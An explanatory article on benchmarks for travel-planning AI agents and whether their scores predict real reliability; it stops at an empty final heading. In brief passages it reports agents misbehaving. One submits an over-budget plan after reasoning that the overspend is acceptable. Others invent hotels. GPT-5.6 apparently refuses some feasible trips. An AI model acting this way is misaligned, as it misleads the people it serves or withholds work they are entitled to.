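# Tool-use benchmarks for travel-planning agents and whether their scores reflect real-world reliability

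## How travel-planning agents work and how they are tested

A travel-planning agent is a language model that searches travel data through software tools and uses the results to build an itinerary or change a booking. One tool searches flights, another lists hotels, and a third changes reservations. Without tools, the model has no timetable to consult and may invent a flight number. Researchers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. How well the scores predict an agent's performance on real trips depends on details of the tests that a single percentage does not show.

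A travel-planning agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to a program, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. Software around the model runs the program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or gives its answer. The usual form of this loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), which interleaved a model's written reasoning with its actions. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal-assistant agent, lists the steps as a thought, an action, an observation, and then the next thought. Only the action, which is the tool call, can change anything outside the model's own text. The observation is the tool's result, and it gives the model a chance to drop a mistaken assumption before it acts again.

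### One request from start to finish

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that draws itineraries from a fixed database, gives a simple example of a request. One traveller wants to visit Charlotte from Gulfport between 5 and 7 March 2022 on a budget of $1,800.

An agent first looks for a way to get there by writing FlightSearch[Gulfport, Charlotte, 2022-03-05]. The program returns that day's flights with their times and prices. If there are none, the agent has to try something else, such as a distance tool that also estimates the cost of driving or taking a taxi. The agent then searches for a flight home by swapping the cities and changing the date to 7 March. Next, AccommodationSearch[Charlotte] returns lodgings with their prices, room types, house rules and minimum stays. The traveller is sleeping in Charlotte for only two nights, so a room with a three-night minimum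 won't work. AttractionSearch[Charlotte] returns museums and parks, and a restaurant search returns places to eat. The agent saves useful results in a notebook after finding them, because the final planning step has access only to the notebook.

The agent then writes the plan. The benchmark's instructions include an example plan for a similar trip, from Ithaca to Charlotte. The flight lands at 07:46 on the first day, and the plan lists places for breakfast, lunch and dinner, a history museum and a room. The second day includes another museum and a park, and the flight home leaves at 21:42 on the third day.

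A plan like this has to satisfy constraints, the conditions that make it acceptable. The traveller states some of them, such as the budget, and leaves others unstated, such as the fact that nobody can be in two cities at once. One agent that Xie and colleagues tested put its traveller on an 08:20 flight out of Houston and then scheduled a museum, a park and lunch in Houston for the same day.

Budgets cause a different problem, because every choice draws on the same money. In another of the 2024 runs, an agent priced a three-day trip from Detroit to San Diego one day at a time, with a limit of $3,000. The days cost $1,412, $721 and $1,114, a total of $3,247. The agent switched to a cheaper lunch and then a cheaper breakfast, which reduced the total to $3,216. It did not change the flights or the room, reasoned that a slight overspend might be acceptable, and submitted the plan. Unlike a human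 travel agent, it could not check with the customer first. Under the benchmark's rules, a plan fails whether it is $216 or $2,000 over budget.

### Composing a trip and serving a customer

The Charlotte request is an example of composing an itinerary. The agent only reads data, many plans would be equally good, and the traveller can check the result before paying for anything.

Benchmarks also test a second job, airline customer service, in which the agent handles requests to book, change or cancel flights under the company's rules. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service that includes an airline, provides a written policy and a reservation database. The agent can read and change the database only through tool calls, and the customer sees only the agent's messages.

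The software enforces some of the rules. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy text. For example, the free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but the agent has to enter the number of bags to charge for. An agent that misreads the policy can therefore overcharge a customer without triggering an error.

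Agents also have to get missing details from the customer. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses an adapted version of the airline test in which customers open with a request as vague as "I need to cancel a booking", and the agent has to find out whose booking it is and which one.

A person can fix a bad itinerary before acting on it, but a wrong cancellation has already happened by the time anyone notices. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. The same success rate can therefore be high enough for drafting itineraries but far too low for issuing refunds.

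### The parts of a test

A test starts with a task, which consists of a request, starting data and a definition of success. The agent works on it in a sandbox, the closed set of tools and data that the benchmark provides. Each attempt should start from a clean copy, since leftovers from an earlier attempt can help or hinder the next one. The test always measures a language model together with the software that runs its loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, stresses that the score reflects both, so the same model can do better or worse with different software.

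Customer-service tests also need someone to play the customer. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so developers use a user simulator, a second language model given a customer's identity and goal. The simulator can make mistakes, which can raise or lower the agent's score.

The last part of the test is the grader. Anthropic's guide distinguishes what an agent reports from what it did. An agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Travel benchmarks determine success in three main ways.

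Fixed rules work well for checking itineraries. A script adds up the costs, checks the dates and looks up every hotel in the database, and any plan that meets all the conditions passes. The script gives the same result for the same plan every time, but it can only check conditions written as rules, and it needs the plan in a strict format. Xie and colleagues let agents write in ordinary language and had GPT-4-Turbo convert the plans before the script ran, so an agent's score also depended on how the model interpreted its plan. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of complete trips in an invented world, avoids that step by making agents submit the plan through a tool.

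The airline tests mostly compare an agent's result with the outcome that the developers recorded as correct. In the version that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* used, the final database had to match the recorded one exactly. This check is objective and easy to run, but it can fail a good solution or pass a bad one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the recorded answer did. *τ-bench* warns that an agent might also earn full marks after breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

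When neither rules nor an answer key are enough, developers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge can assess tone or the clarity of an explanation, but its verdicts may change from run to run. Qi and colleagues excluded LLM judges from their benchmark because of evidence that they favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers like their own. Anthropic accepts LLM judges in its guide but advises developers to check them regularly against human experts.

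Faulty grading can make an agent's score too low. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark unrelated to travel. A researcher at Anthropic then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer had to be "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and the program around it was made less restrictive.

Faults in different parts of a test can also compound, and one part working well does not make up for faults in another. Even a perfect grader, for example, cannot correct for a wrong answer in a task's key. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes estimating the combined effect by multiplying the shares that each part retains. If the tasks lose 30% of what the test should capture, the simulated customers lose 20% and the grader loses 25%, the score retains at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as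 a heuristic rather than a theorem, and it is hard to apply because the grader's share could not be quantified for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the paper.

### Why developers freeze the data

Benchmarks mostly avoid live data, meaning prices, availability and rules that come from a working travel service at the moment of the request. If two agents searched real fares a week apart, one might find a $300 flight that was gone by the time the other looked, and nobody could tell whether the better plan came from the better agent. For this reason, Xie and colleagues chose what they call a "static and closed" sandbox. *UserBench* (2025), which tests how well agents work out a user's travel preferences, goes further and generates its flight and hotel options in advance. A task can have more than a hundred options, of which some fit every preference, some violate at least one and some are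 irrelevant. The stated aim was to study reasoning about the user without the difficulties of online search.

Frozen data also makes plans easier to grade. A script can prove that a plan is feasible only if the prices, locations and routes are consistent. Qi and colleagues invented all their flights and hotels to guarantee this consistency. They could then show that every solvable task has at least one plan that earns full marks, and that certain other requests are impossible. What they call a "scraped, drifting corpus" could not have given them that guarantee, and republishing real listings would have raised copyright and privacy problems.

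Freezing the data produces a world that only partly resembles real travel. Xie and colleagues took lodgings from a set of Airbnb listings and assigned them to cities at random, so the reference answer for Charlotte books the traveller into an "Affordable Spacious Refurbished Room in Bushwick!", a neighbourhood of Brooklyn. They also assigned restaurants and house rules at random. The flight schedules are real ones from March 2022, but each fare is the distance multiplied by a random number between 0.2 and 0.5, so it doesn't depend on demand or on how late the traveller books.

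The comparison between agents is still fair because they all face the same artificial world, but that world does not change during a run. *TravelPlanner* includes pairs of cities with no flight between them, which forces an agent to find another way, but a flight that exists at the start of a run still exists at the end. Fares do not rise between the search and the payment, and nobody else takes the last room. An agent can get a perfect score without ever checking a price twice, a habit that would cost a real traveller money. Anthropic's guide lists as a drawback of automated tests that they can create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

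### Reliability and predictive validity

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean how an agent behaves apart from its average success, which is stricter than the everyday sense of usually succeeding. They divide it into four properties, measured by twelve metrics in total. A consistent agent produces the same result when it receives the same request repeatedly. A robust agent copes when a customer rephrases the request or a tool times out. An agent is predictable if its stated confidence matches its results, and safe if its failures do limited damage.

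An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. For example, two agents could each succeed on 90% of requests. One fails on every trip with more than three cities and on nothing else, so a company could pass those trips to its staff. The other's failures follow no pattern, which makes it harder to work with. A benchmark that runs each task once under fixed conditions cannot distinguish the two agents or show whether either would complete the same task the next day.

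(Test theorists use "reliability" for something else, the stability of a measurement. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) uses it that way. Here it always describes the agent.)

A test's predictive validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which its scores forecast performance in actual use. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to measure it. Researchers give people the test, later obtain an independent measure of the outcome that matters, and compute the correlation between the two. In the paper's example, an employer gives applicants a test with blocks. The employer has no interest in blocks, but the score may predict something the employer does care about.

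For travel-planning agents, the equivalent study would score several agents on a benchmark, use them all with real customers, and count how many trips needed repair over the following months. If fewer of the high-scoring agents' trips needed repair, the benchmark would have predictive validity for that service and that kind of customer.

A study of commonsense reasoning shows why it is risky to assume that benchmark scores predict performance elsewhere. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 language models on four well-known benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should need the same skill. The benchmark scores gave consistent predictions for only a few of the eight tasks. Reworked versions of the benchmarks, designed to remove known flaws, did not predict performance substantially better. Correcting a benchmark's errors is still worthwhile, but it does not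 by itself make the scores predictive. The eight tasks were also multiple-choice tests, which are much less demanding than serving paying customers.

Travel benchmarks have an advantage over the block test because they resemble the job. Cronbach and Meehl recognise that when a test samples the work itself, behaviour in the test can matter in its own right, and the question becomes whether the sample is fair. A set of airline requests with a realistic policy is arguably a fair sample, but less so with each feature of real travel that the sandbox lacks.

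Three questions therefore apply to any travel benchmark. The first is whether the score is based on whole trips or single conditions, on the final database or the conversation that led to it, and on one attempt or several. The second is what the test setting leaves out, such as changing prices, impatient customers or failed payments. The third is what evidence links the score to how agents perform in real use.

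The third question is the hardest to answer, and agreement with another benchmark does not answer it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, coding and customer service. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Strong models tend to do well on all kinds of tests, so two travel benchmarks can rank agents in the same order even if both miss the problems that occur on real trips. Better evidence would come from tests with people instead of simulated customers, tests on working travel sites, or records of what agents did after a company deployed them.

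## TravelPlanner: itineraries from a fixed database

In early 2024, the best agent produced an acceptable itinerary for 0.6% of the requests in TravelPlanner. A year later, two systems did so for more than 90%. Most of that rise came from methods that use the benchmark's rules to find or correct a plan. A high score therefore shows only that the plans satisfy those rules, some of which have little to do with whether a trip would work.

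### The requests and the database

Xie and colleagues prepared 1,225 requests: 45 for training agents, 180 for validation (trying out an agent before the final test) and 1,000 for the final test. Each trip lasts three, five or seven days and covers one, two or three cities. Requests for longer trips name only a state as the destination, so the agent has to choose cities it can travel between.

An easy request is for one traveller with a budget. A medium one is for a group and adds a condition about food, the type of room or the house rules. In one example, seven people with pets want to spend five days in two Colorado cities, starting from Omaha, on a budget of $35,300. A hard request has three conditions, which can include a ban on flying or driving.

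GPT-4 wrote TravelPlanner's requests from randomly chosen combinations of cities, dates and conditions. Twenty graduate students then planned every trip by hand, at about 12 minutes per plan, which guarantees that each request has at least one solution. The researchers used the cost of the students' plans to reset the budgets, because generous budgets would have let too many plans pass.

Agents have six search tools, including one that lists the cities in a state. The database behind them has about 3.9 million records, but 99% are flights. It has only 5,064 lodgings and 9,552 restaurants. The data covers only 2022, so some agents that entered wrong dates got no results and kept repeating the search until the run ended.

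The benchmark has two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent gathers information with the tools and then writes a plan, within 30 steps in total. In the sole-planning mode, the agent is given the relevant records for the cities in the student's plan and only has to write a plan from them. Comparing the two modes shows how much of an agent's difficulty comes from searching and how much from planning.

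### Thirteen rules and three pass rates

The grading script checks eight unstated "commonsense" constraints and five "hard" constraints that the traveller states. The last column below gives GPT-4-Turbo's 2024 pass rates in the sole-planning mode, from its worst difficulty level to its best.

| Constraint | What the plan has to do | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | | |
| Within sandbox | Use only places and flights in the database | 72–79% |
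| Complete information | Leave out nothing essential, such as a room | 95–96% |
| Within current city | Keep each day's activities in that day's city | 81–89% |
| Reasonable city route | Move between cities in a sensible order | 99–100% |
| Diverse restaurants | Never use a restaurant twice | 88–91% |
| Diverse attractions | Never visit an attraction twice | 100% |
| Non-conflicting transport | Avoid combinations such as flying and driving one's own car | 57–88% |
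| Minimum nights | Stay as long as the lodging requires | 29–37% |
| *Hard* | | |
| Budget | Stay within the total | 25–37% |
| Room rule | Allow pets, smoking, parties, visitors or young children, as requested | 32–44% |
| Room type | Provide, for example, a private room | 46–57% |
| Cuisine | Include the requested kinds of food | 47–58% |
| Transport | Avoid flying or driving, as requested | 78% (hard requests only) |

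Xie and colleagues summarise the results in three rates. The micro pass rate is the share of applicable constraints that the plans met. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that met every constraint in one family, either commonsense or hard. The final pass rate is the share of plans that met every constraint in both families.

If an agent writes two plans, one meeting all eight commonsense constraints and the other meeting six, its commonsense micro rate is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, but its macro rate is 50%. The macro rate is closer to what a traveller cares about, because one missing night of accommodation is enough to ruin a trip.

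### Why 80% of the rules gave 4% of the trips

With tools, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests, and the other four models passed none. With the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4%.

In the sole-planning mode, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints (the micro rate), but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight (the macro rate). Compounding explains most of this gap. If an agent had an 80.6% chance of meeting each constraint, and its failures were independent, it would meet all eight in 0.806⁸ of its plans, or about 18%. Plans also had to meet the hard constraints, which GPT-4-Turbo's did in 23.1% of cases, and this lowered the final pass rate to 4.4%.

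The calculation treats the eight constraints as equally difficult, but their difficulty varied widely. GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction but broke the minimum-nights rule in about two thirds of its plans. Multiplying the actual pass rates at each difficulty level, and then averaging over the test set, gives about 12%. The observed 15.2% is higher, probably because the failures were not independent and tended to occur in the same plans, which left more plans with no failures.

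If GPT-4-Turbo had always obeyed the minimum-nights rule and done everything else the same, the 12% would have been about 37%. The rule is hard to follow partly because the search tool takes a city but no dates, so it returns rooms that the traveller cannot use. The sandbox is harder than real life in this respect, because a booking site normally asks for dates first and hides rooms with a longer minimum stay.

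Agents produced worse plans when they had to search for the information themselves. On seven-day trips, GPT-4-Turbo saved the results of 0.8 flight searches on average, when the reference plans needed four. It then made up the missing details, and only about a third of its plans kept to places and flights in the database. A simple program that always chose the cheapest option met all the stated constraints in 31.8% of its plans, a higher share than GPT-4-Turbo achieved even when given the information. However, none of the program's plans met all the commonsense constraints.

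### Leaving the search to a program

At first, better models raised scores only slowly. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview all the information it needed, and its pass rate was 10%. They achieved a much higher pass rate when the language model didn't do the planning itself.

Their system uses a solver, a program that takes a list of logical and numerical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. GPT-4 breaks the request into steps, such as "the first journey is on the first day and the last is on the third", and translates each step into code that searches the database and states the condition formally. The solver then chooses the flights, rooms and restaurants. The system passed 93.9% of the test requests.

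GPT-4's job was easier because it no longer had to track a budget, a minimum stay and a list of used restaurants while writing, but it was not much better at planning than before. The researchers also did part of the job by writing three worked examples for the prompt, with steps and code that cover almost every type of condition in the benchmark. According to *TREK* (2026), other travel planners with solvers have also scored well above language models alone on TravelPlanner.

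A solver can also identify which conditions conflict when a request is impossible. TravelPlanner's score misses this advantage because every request in the benchmark has a solution. In one case outside the benchmark, there was no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, so the language model searched for destinations that did have flights and suggested one. Hao and colleagues used suggestions like this to make 81.6% of the impossible requests in one small set solvable, and 91.7% in another.

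*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports similar scores without a solver. In its method, Mind Evolution, a language model writes many candidate plans, and an ordinary program checks each one and describes its faults. The model then analyses the faults in the role of a critic and, in the role of an author, rewrites the plan or combines parts of several. Better plans are more likely to survive into the next round, and the process continues until a plan passes or the limit of 800 candidates is reached.

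Gemini 1.5 Flash, given the information it needed, passed 5.6% of requests when it wrote one plan. It passed 55.6% when it wrote up to 800 separate plans without feedback and stopped at the first that passed the check. Mind Evolution reached 95.6%, and a stronger model solved the remaining validation requests.

A tenfold gain from repeated attempts alone shows how much the checker contributes. It tests every rule, including those the request leaves out. The method has real uses, since a travel company could write a similar program for prices, dates and minimum stays, though not for everything a particular customer would object to.

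### Training on the benchmark's own metrics

Solvers and checkers help while the agent is planning, whereas reinforcement learning uses the rules earlier, to train the model. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Xie and colleagues encourage this on the training set, so it is not cheating.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, a study from LinkedIn, used TravelPlanner's metrics as the score. In its most detailed form, a plan in the correct format earns

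reward = commonsense micro + hard micro + commonsense macro + hard macro + final pass.

For a single plan, the two micro terms are fractions and the other three are either 0 or 1. A perfect plan scores 5. A plan that meets all the traveller's requests but uses one restaurant twice scores 7/8 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0, or 2.875. This scoring therefore strongly pushes the model to learn the unstated rules.

Partial credit was essential for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. When only a perfect plan earned a reward, all five training runs ended with a score of zero. With partial credit and longer training, the model improved from 0% to 56.4%, and a version with 32 billion parameters improved from 0.6% to 56.9%. GPT-5 scored 21.2% with the same tools and no special training.

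Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, went further by training a 7-billion-parameter model. They generated thousands of new requests in the style of the benchmark and had a stronger model attempt 5,000 of them. Their model first learned to imitate 1,198 successful attempts, which raised its score from 0.1% to 19.7%. Reinforcement learning on another 1,000 requests then raised the score to 62.8%. That appears to be the best result of 2026 for an agent that must find its own information. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 11.8%.

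The software around a model can matter as much as training. In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-flash had a pass rate of 15.3% with the plain ReAct loop and 51.5% with MemP, which stores procedures from earlier tasks for reuse.

Separating the results by the two families of constraints, as the table does, shows an important difference between these agents that is not visible in the final rates. The table's Planner-R1 row comes from a shorter training run than the one that scored 56.9%.

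| Agent, with tools | Met all commonsense constraints | Met all stated constraints | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 2.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 23.4% | 71.1% | 21.2% |
| Planner-R1, 32 billion parameters (2025) | 78.5% | 55.1% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, ReAct (2026) | 19.1% | 36.4% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash, MemP (2026) | 55.5% | 59.5% | 51.5% |
| Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model (2026) | 87.4% | 66.5% | 62.8% |

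GPT-5 met the traveller's stated requirements more often than any other agent, including the one with an overall score three times as high. The trained models scored higher than GPT-5 only because they followed the unstated rules more often. Whether they are better at planning trips depends on which of those rules GPT-5 broke.

Some of GPT-5's failures would have ruined a trip. Zhu and colleagues show plans in which it did not return the traveller home, or booked one night at a lodging that required two. For a party of eight going to New York, it left out meals and invented hotels. Other failures would hardly have mattered. For example, it failed two of the requests shown because it chose the same restaurant twice. The study does not report how many of GPT-5's failures were of each kind, so readers cannot tell from the 21.2% how many of the rejected trips a person could have taken.

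The evidence is mixed on whether the training taught general planning or mostly how to do well on this benchmark. After training on TravelPlanner, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 28.0% to 33.9% on simulated retail customer service, and from 11.3% to 19.5% on the trip-planning part of Natural Plan, a separate benchmark. That 19.5% is still far below the mid-fifties it reached on TravelPlanner. The reward that produced Wu and colleagues' 62.8% also lowered that model's average accuracy on factual questions from 41.9% to 36.7%, which they attribute to overfitting to TravelPlanner's format.

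*Behavior2Trip* (2026) describes an agent trained for a different travel benchmark, to infer travellers' preferences from their past behaviour. Its model is from the same family and of the same size as the smaller Planner-R1, but it passed 9.0% of TravelPlanner, against 56.4% for Planner-R1. The two projects differ in other ways too, so the comparison is rough, but training for travel in general seems to help much less on TravelPlanner than training on these thirteen rules.

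### Rules that a traveller might not share

In *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents*, Zhang, Deik and colleagues (2024) objected to two of the rules, both of which penalise normal things to do on a trip. A plan fails if the traveller returns to a restaurant. It also fails if the traveller eats at the airport, because the script treats the airport as an invented place to eat.

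The example plan in the benchmark's own instructions breaks the first rule, against repeating restaurants. The traveller eats at the Olive Tree Cafe for breakfast on the second day and lunch on the third. The instructions GPT-4-Turbo received when it scored 4.4% did not mention the rule, although those for two other planning methods asked for varied meals. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and say their criteria reflect a consensus among themselves.

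Zhang and colleagues measured what this ignorance costs. Their system divides the work among several copies of a language model: a manager splits up the task, others search, and a last one assembles the plan. They ran it with GPT-4 on the 308 three-day test requests, once without any explanation of the odd rules and once with a hint about them. The final pass rate rose from 22.4% to a reported 42.7%. (Their breakdown by difficulty adds up to 124 plans, which would be 40.3%.)

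The hint barely changed the share of plans that met every constraint the traveller stated, which was 46.1% without it and 45.1% with it. Nearly all the improvement was in the commonsense constraints, where the share of plans that met all of them rose from 29.6% to 50.0%. An agent can therefore gain almost 20 points on TravelPlanner without getting better at doing what the traveller asked.

The size of the effect is uncertain, though. On the 60 three-day validation requests, the same hint raised the final rate only from 31.7% to 33.3%. On the test requests, it added only about two points for GPT-4 working alone, whether with tools or with the information supplied. Zhang and colleagues ran each request once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. A hint also helps only an agent that is otherwise close to passing, because a plan with an invented hotel fails no matter how varied its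 restaurants are.

In other respects the rules are too lenient. A plan lists each day's attractions without visiting times, so the script cannot check whether a museum will be open or whether the traveller can get from one place to the next. The data is also unusually tidy. *VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark built on web pages, criticises TravelPlanner and several of its successors for giving agents clean records from a tool, so that they never have to find and verify information in messy or ambiguous text.

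### Requests written by people

GPT-4 wrote each TravelPlanner request from a list of fields, such as a budget and a room type. The requests are easy to translate into formal conditions because a solver-based agent only has to recover that list.

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests that people wrote themselves. It covers ten Chinese cities and, unlike TravelPlanner, includes opening hours and movement within a city. The human requests come from questionnaires, with 154 used for validation and 1,000 for the test. The benchmark also has synthetic requests similar to TravelPlanner's. To grade the plans, the researchers designed a small programming language that can express conditions TravelPlanner has no category for, such as a limit on dining costs alone or an arrival in Shanghai before 6 pm on the second day.

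The best general approach resembles Hao and colleagues' system. A language model translates the request into the formal language, and a search program then builds the itinerary, going back whenever it breaks a condition. With the model DeepSeek-V3, it had the following success rates:

| Requests | Passed | Passed with a correct translation supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, easy | 52.6% | 74.0% |
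| Written by people, validation | 37.0% | 45.4% |
| Written by people, test | 23.3% | 31.6% |

Language models that planned without a search program passed at most 2.6% of the human validation requests.

One reason for the decline is that people leave some of their requirements implicit. Someone who asks for "local cuisine" means one style of cooking in Shanghai and another in Beijing. A parent who says their children cannot eat spicy food is ruling out Sichuan restaurants without naming them. In the human test set, 78.4% of the formal conditions require an inference of this kind about a place or category, compared with 5.4% in TravelPlanner.

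People also combine constraints in unexpected ways. TravelPlanner has 10 combinations of constraint types, while the human test set has about 100. The models correctly translated 93% of requests whose structure resembled one they had already seen, but 12% of those with new structures, which made up 84% of the cases.

Translation is only part of the problem. The last column of the table shows that even with a perfect formal version of each request, the system passed fewer than a third of the human test set. Search is harder because each request involves more than 1,200 candidate places, and the program had five minutes per request. Another solver-based method needed about 600,000 conditions to describe a two-day trip, even with the list cut to 22 places. It passed fewer than 9% of the easy requests.

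Methods that did well on TravelPlanner also scored lower on ChinaTravel. LLM-Modulo, in which a checker sends a language model's plan back for correction, passed 20% of TravelPlanner's tasks with GPT-4-Turbo and 65% with o1-preview. On ChinaTravel, with other models, it passed at most 7% of the easy requests, even though its checker covered every rule. After three to five rounds of correction, it fixed no more than one error per round.

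The comparison between synthetic and human requests cannot separate the effect of artificiality from that of simplicity, because the easy synthetic requests add only one condition to the basic trip. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be much better at working out what a parent means by food that is not spicy. Still, Shao and colleagues describe setups like TravelPlanner's, with template requests and a fixed list of constraints, as "near saturation", and their results support that. A system that passes over 90% of such requests has shown that it can search a tidy database under known conditions. The ChinaTravel figures suggest that working out the conditions is a separate skill, and that TravelPlanner hardly tests it.

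## TREK: complete trips in an invented but consistent world

In TREK, an invented world created by Qi and colleagues, the best of 15 agents planned a fully acceptable trip for 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. The best agent was weakest at meeting needs that the request only implies, such as an accessible hotel for a disabled traveller. The grading program checks these needs against fixed lists of facilities that the agents never see, so a low score can result from poor planning or from guessing wrongly which facilities are listed.

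### A database built for grading

TREK's database has 107,195 flights, 55,814 attractions, 39,396 hotels and 10,125 rental cars, or 212,530 records in total. The 375 cities and their airports are real and come from a public list, but everything a traveller could book is fictional.

Because the records are consistent, a script can find the cheapest plan that satisfies a request and set the budget relative to its cost. Half of the 533 solvable tasks have a tight budget, 2–10% above that cost, and the other half have a budget 35–80% above it.

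TREK's reference plans all earn full marks. Ten PhD researchers and five people from the travel industry rated them for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them. The ratings averaged 4.25 out of 5, and Qi and colleagues revised the plans with low or disputed ratings.

TREK tells agents that every record is correct and that they must not refuse a task because the data looks fake or incomplete. This makes sense in an invented world, where a suspicious agent might refuse every task. But on a real booking site, an agent should question a listing that looks wrong, and TREK does not test whether it would.

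### Nine checks and one pass mark

Agents search for flights, hotels, attractions and cars with four tools, which reject badly formed calls and return an error message. A fifth tool submits the plan. A notebook and a travel-time calculator are free to use.

The grading program scores nine dimensions. The table gives the share of applicable tasks on which each of three models earned full marks. Kimi-K2.5 came second overall and DeepSeek-V3.2 came tenth.

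| Dimension | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested items | Include everything the request names, lodging for every night away and an activity in every city | 87.2% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Unstated needs | Book places with facilities that suit the type of traveller | 46.3% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| One destination | Book the right city | 99.6% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
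| Several destinations | Book every city requested | 90.4% | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| Budget | Stay within the total | 94.7% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Nothing invented | Use only flights and places in the database | 94.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Opening hours | Visit attractions when they are open | 94.6% | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Travel time | Leave enough time between stops | 86.7% | 49.3% | 14.6% |
| Impossible requests | Refuse and give the right reason | 97.0% | 93.6% | 91.0% |
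| **Task-perfect rate, solvable tasks** | **Earn full marks on every applicable dimension** | **46.2%** | **17.1%** | **4.9%** |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well as GPT-5.6 on several dimensions, but it usually left too little time between stops. Since one failure is enough to fail the task, its overall score was 4.9%.

Some dimensions give partial marks. The budget score is e^(−4 × overspend), so a plan 25% over budget scores 0.37 and one 50% over scores 0.14. These marks help locate an agent's weaknesses but do not count towards the task-perfect rate, which requires a score of 1. Qi and colleagues also tried a pass mark of 0.95 on every dimension, which allows an overspend of about 1.3%. This changed the result of at most one task per model.

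A plan is invalid, whatever its other scores, if it books nothing, invents anything, schedules most visits outside opening hours, or omits something named in the request. TREK calls these four faults hard gates.

The program gives a plan zero for truthfulness if any booking is invented, because a proportional score would hide serious errors. A plan with 20 bookings, including one hotel that does not exist, would score 95% even though the traveller would have nowhere to sleep.

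"Invented" here means absent from TREK's database. When planning a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Amazon's Nova-Pro scheduled visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower, which are real landmarks but aren't in the database. A real traveller might have been happy with both, but the agent had ignored an instruction to use only search results and could not have looked up their opening hours.

The truthfulness check also ignores prices, because agents may reasonably round them. A plan could list a $140 room at $90 and still pass, as long as the trip fits the budget at the database's prices.

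The timing rules are also uneven. The program requires at least 45 minutes between any two stops, even if they are next door. It never requires a visit to last more than an hour, although TREK's own guidelines recommend three to eight hours for a theme park. Qi and colleagues capped the required length because 26% of the timed visits in the reference plans were shorter than the full recommended minimum. This relaxed rule is part of the reason the reference plans earn full marks.

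### Requests that no plan can satisfy

The other 267 tasks are impossible. In a third of them, the request names a place or type of car that does not exist; in another third, no flight serves a required route; and in the rest, the budget is too low. In one example, a traveller wants to go from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France for three days on $8,400, but the database has no flight on that route.

An agent scores only if it refuses and gives the right reason. The program determines the correct reason from the database, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 97.0% of these tasks, and the weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 23.2%.

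Refusing correctly is easier in TREK than it would be for a travel company. The instructions list the three possible reasons for refusing and explain how to confirm that a named place is missing. They also rule out connecting flights, whereas a human travel agent would look for a connection to Fort-de-France before giving up. Qi and colleagues suggest that a later version could add conflicting opening hours and limited capacity as reasons.

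GPT-5.6 appears to have refused to plan some trips that were possible. The published rates imply that it misjudged whether a trip was possible on 35 of the 800 tasks, 8 of them impossible and 27 solvable. It also failed the check for invented items on 27 solvable tasks. A refusal with no plan probably fails that check too, so GPT-5.6 may have invented very little. An unnecessary refusal harms a traveller much less than a plan that includes a hotel that does not exist.

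If this reading is right, the same 27 refusals explain nearly all of GPT-5.6's failures on destinations, budgets and opening hours. The main remaining problems are missing items, travel times and, above all, unstated needs. If GPT-5.6 had met every unstated need, with no other changes, its task-perfect rate would have been around 80%. How to interpret the 46.2% therefore depends heavily on whether TREK tests unstated needs fairly.

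### Whether an agent could know what the traveller needs

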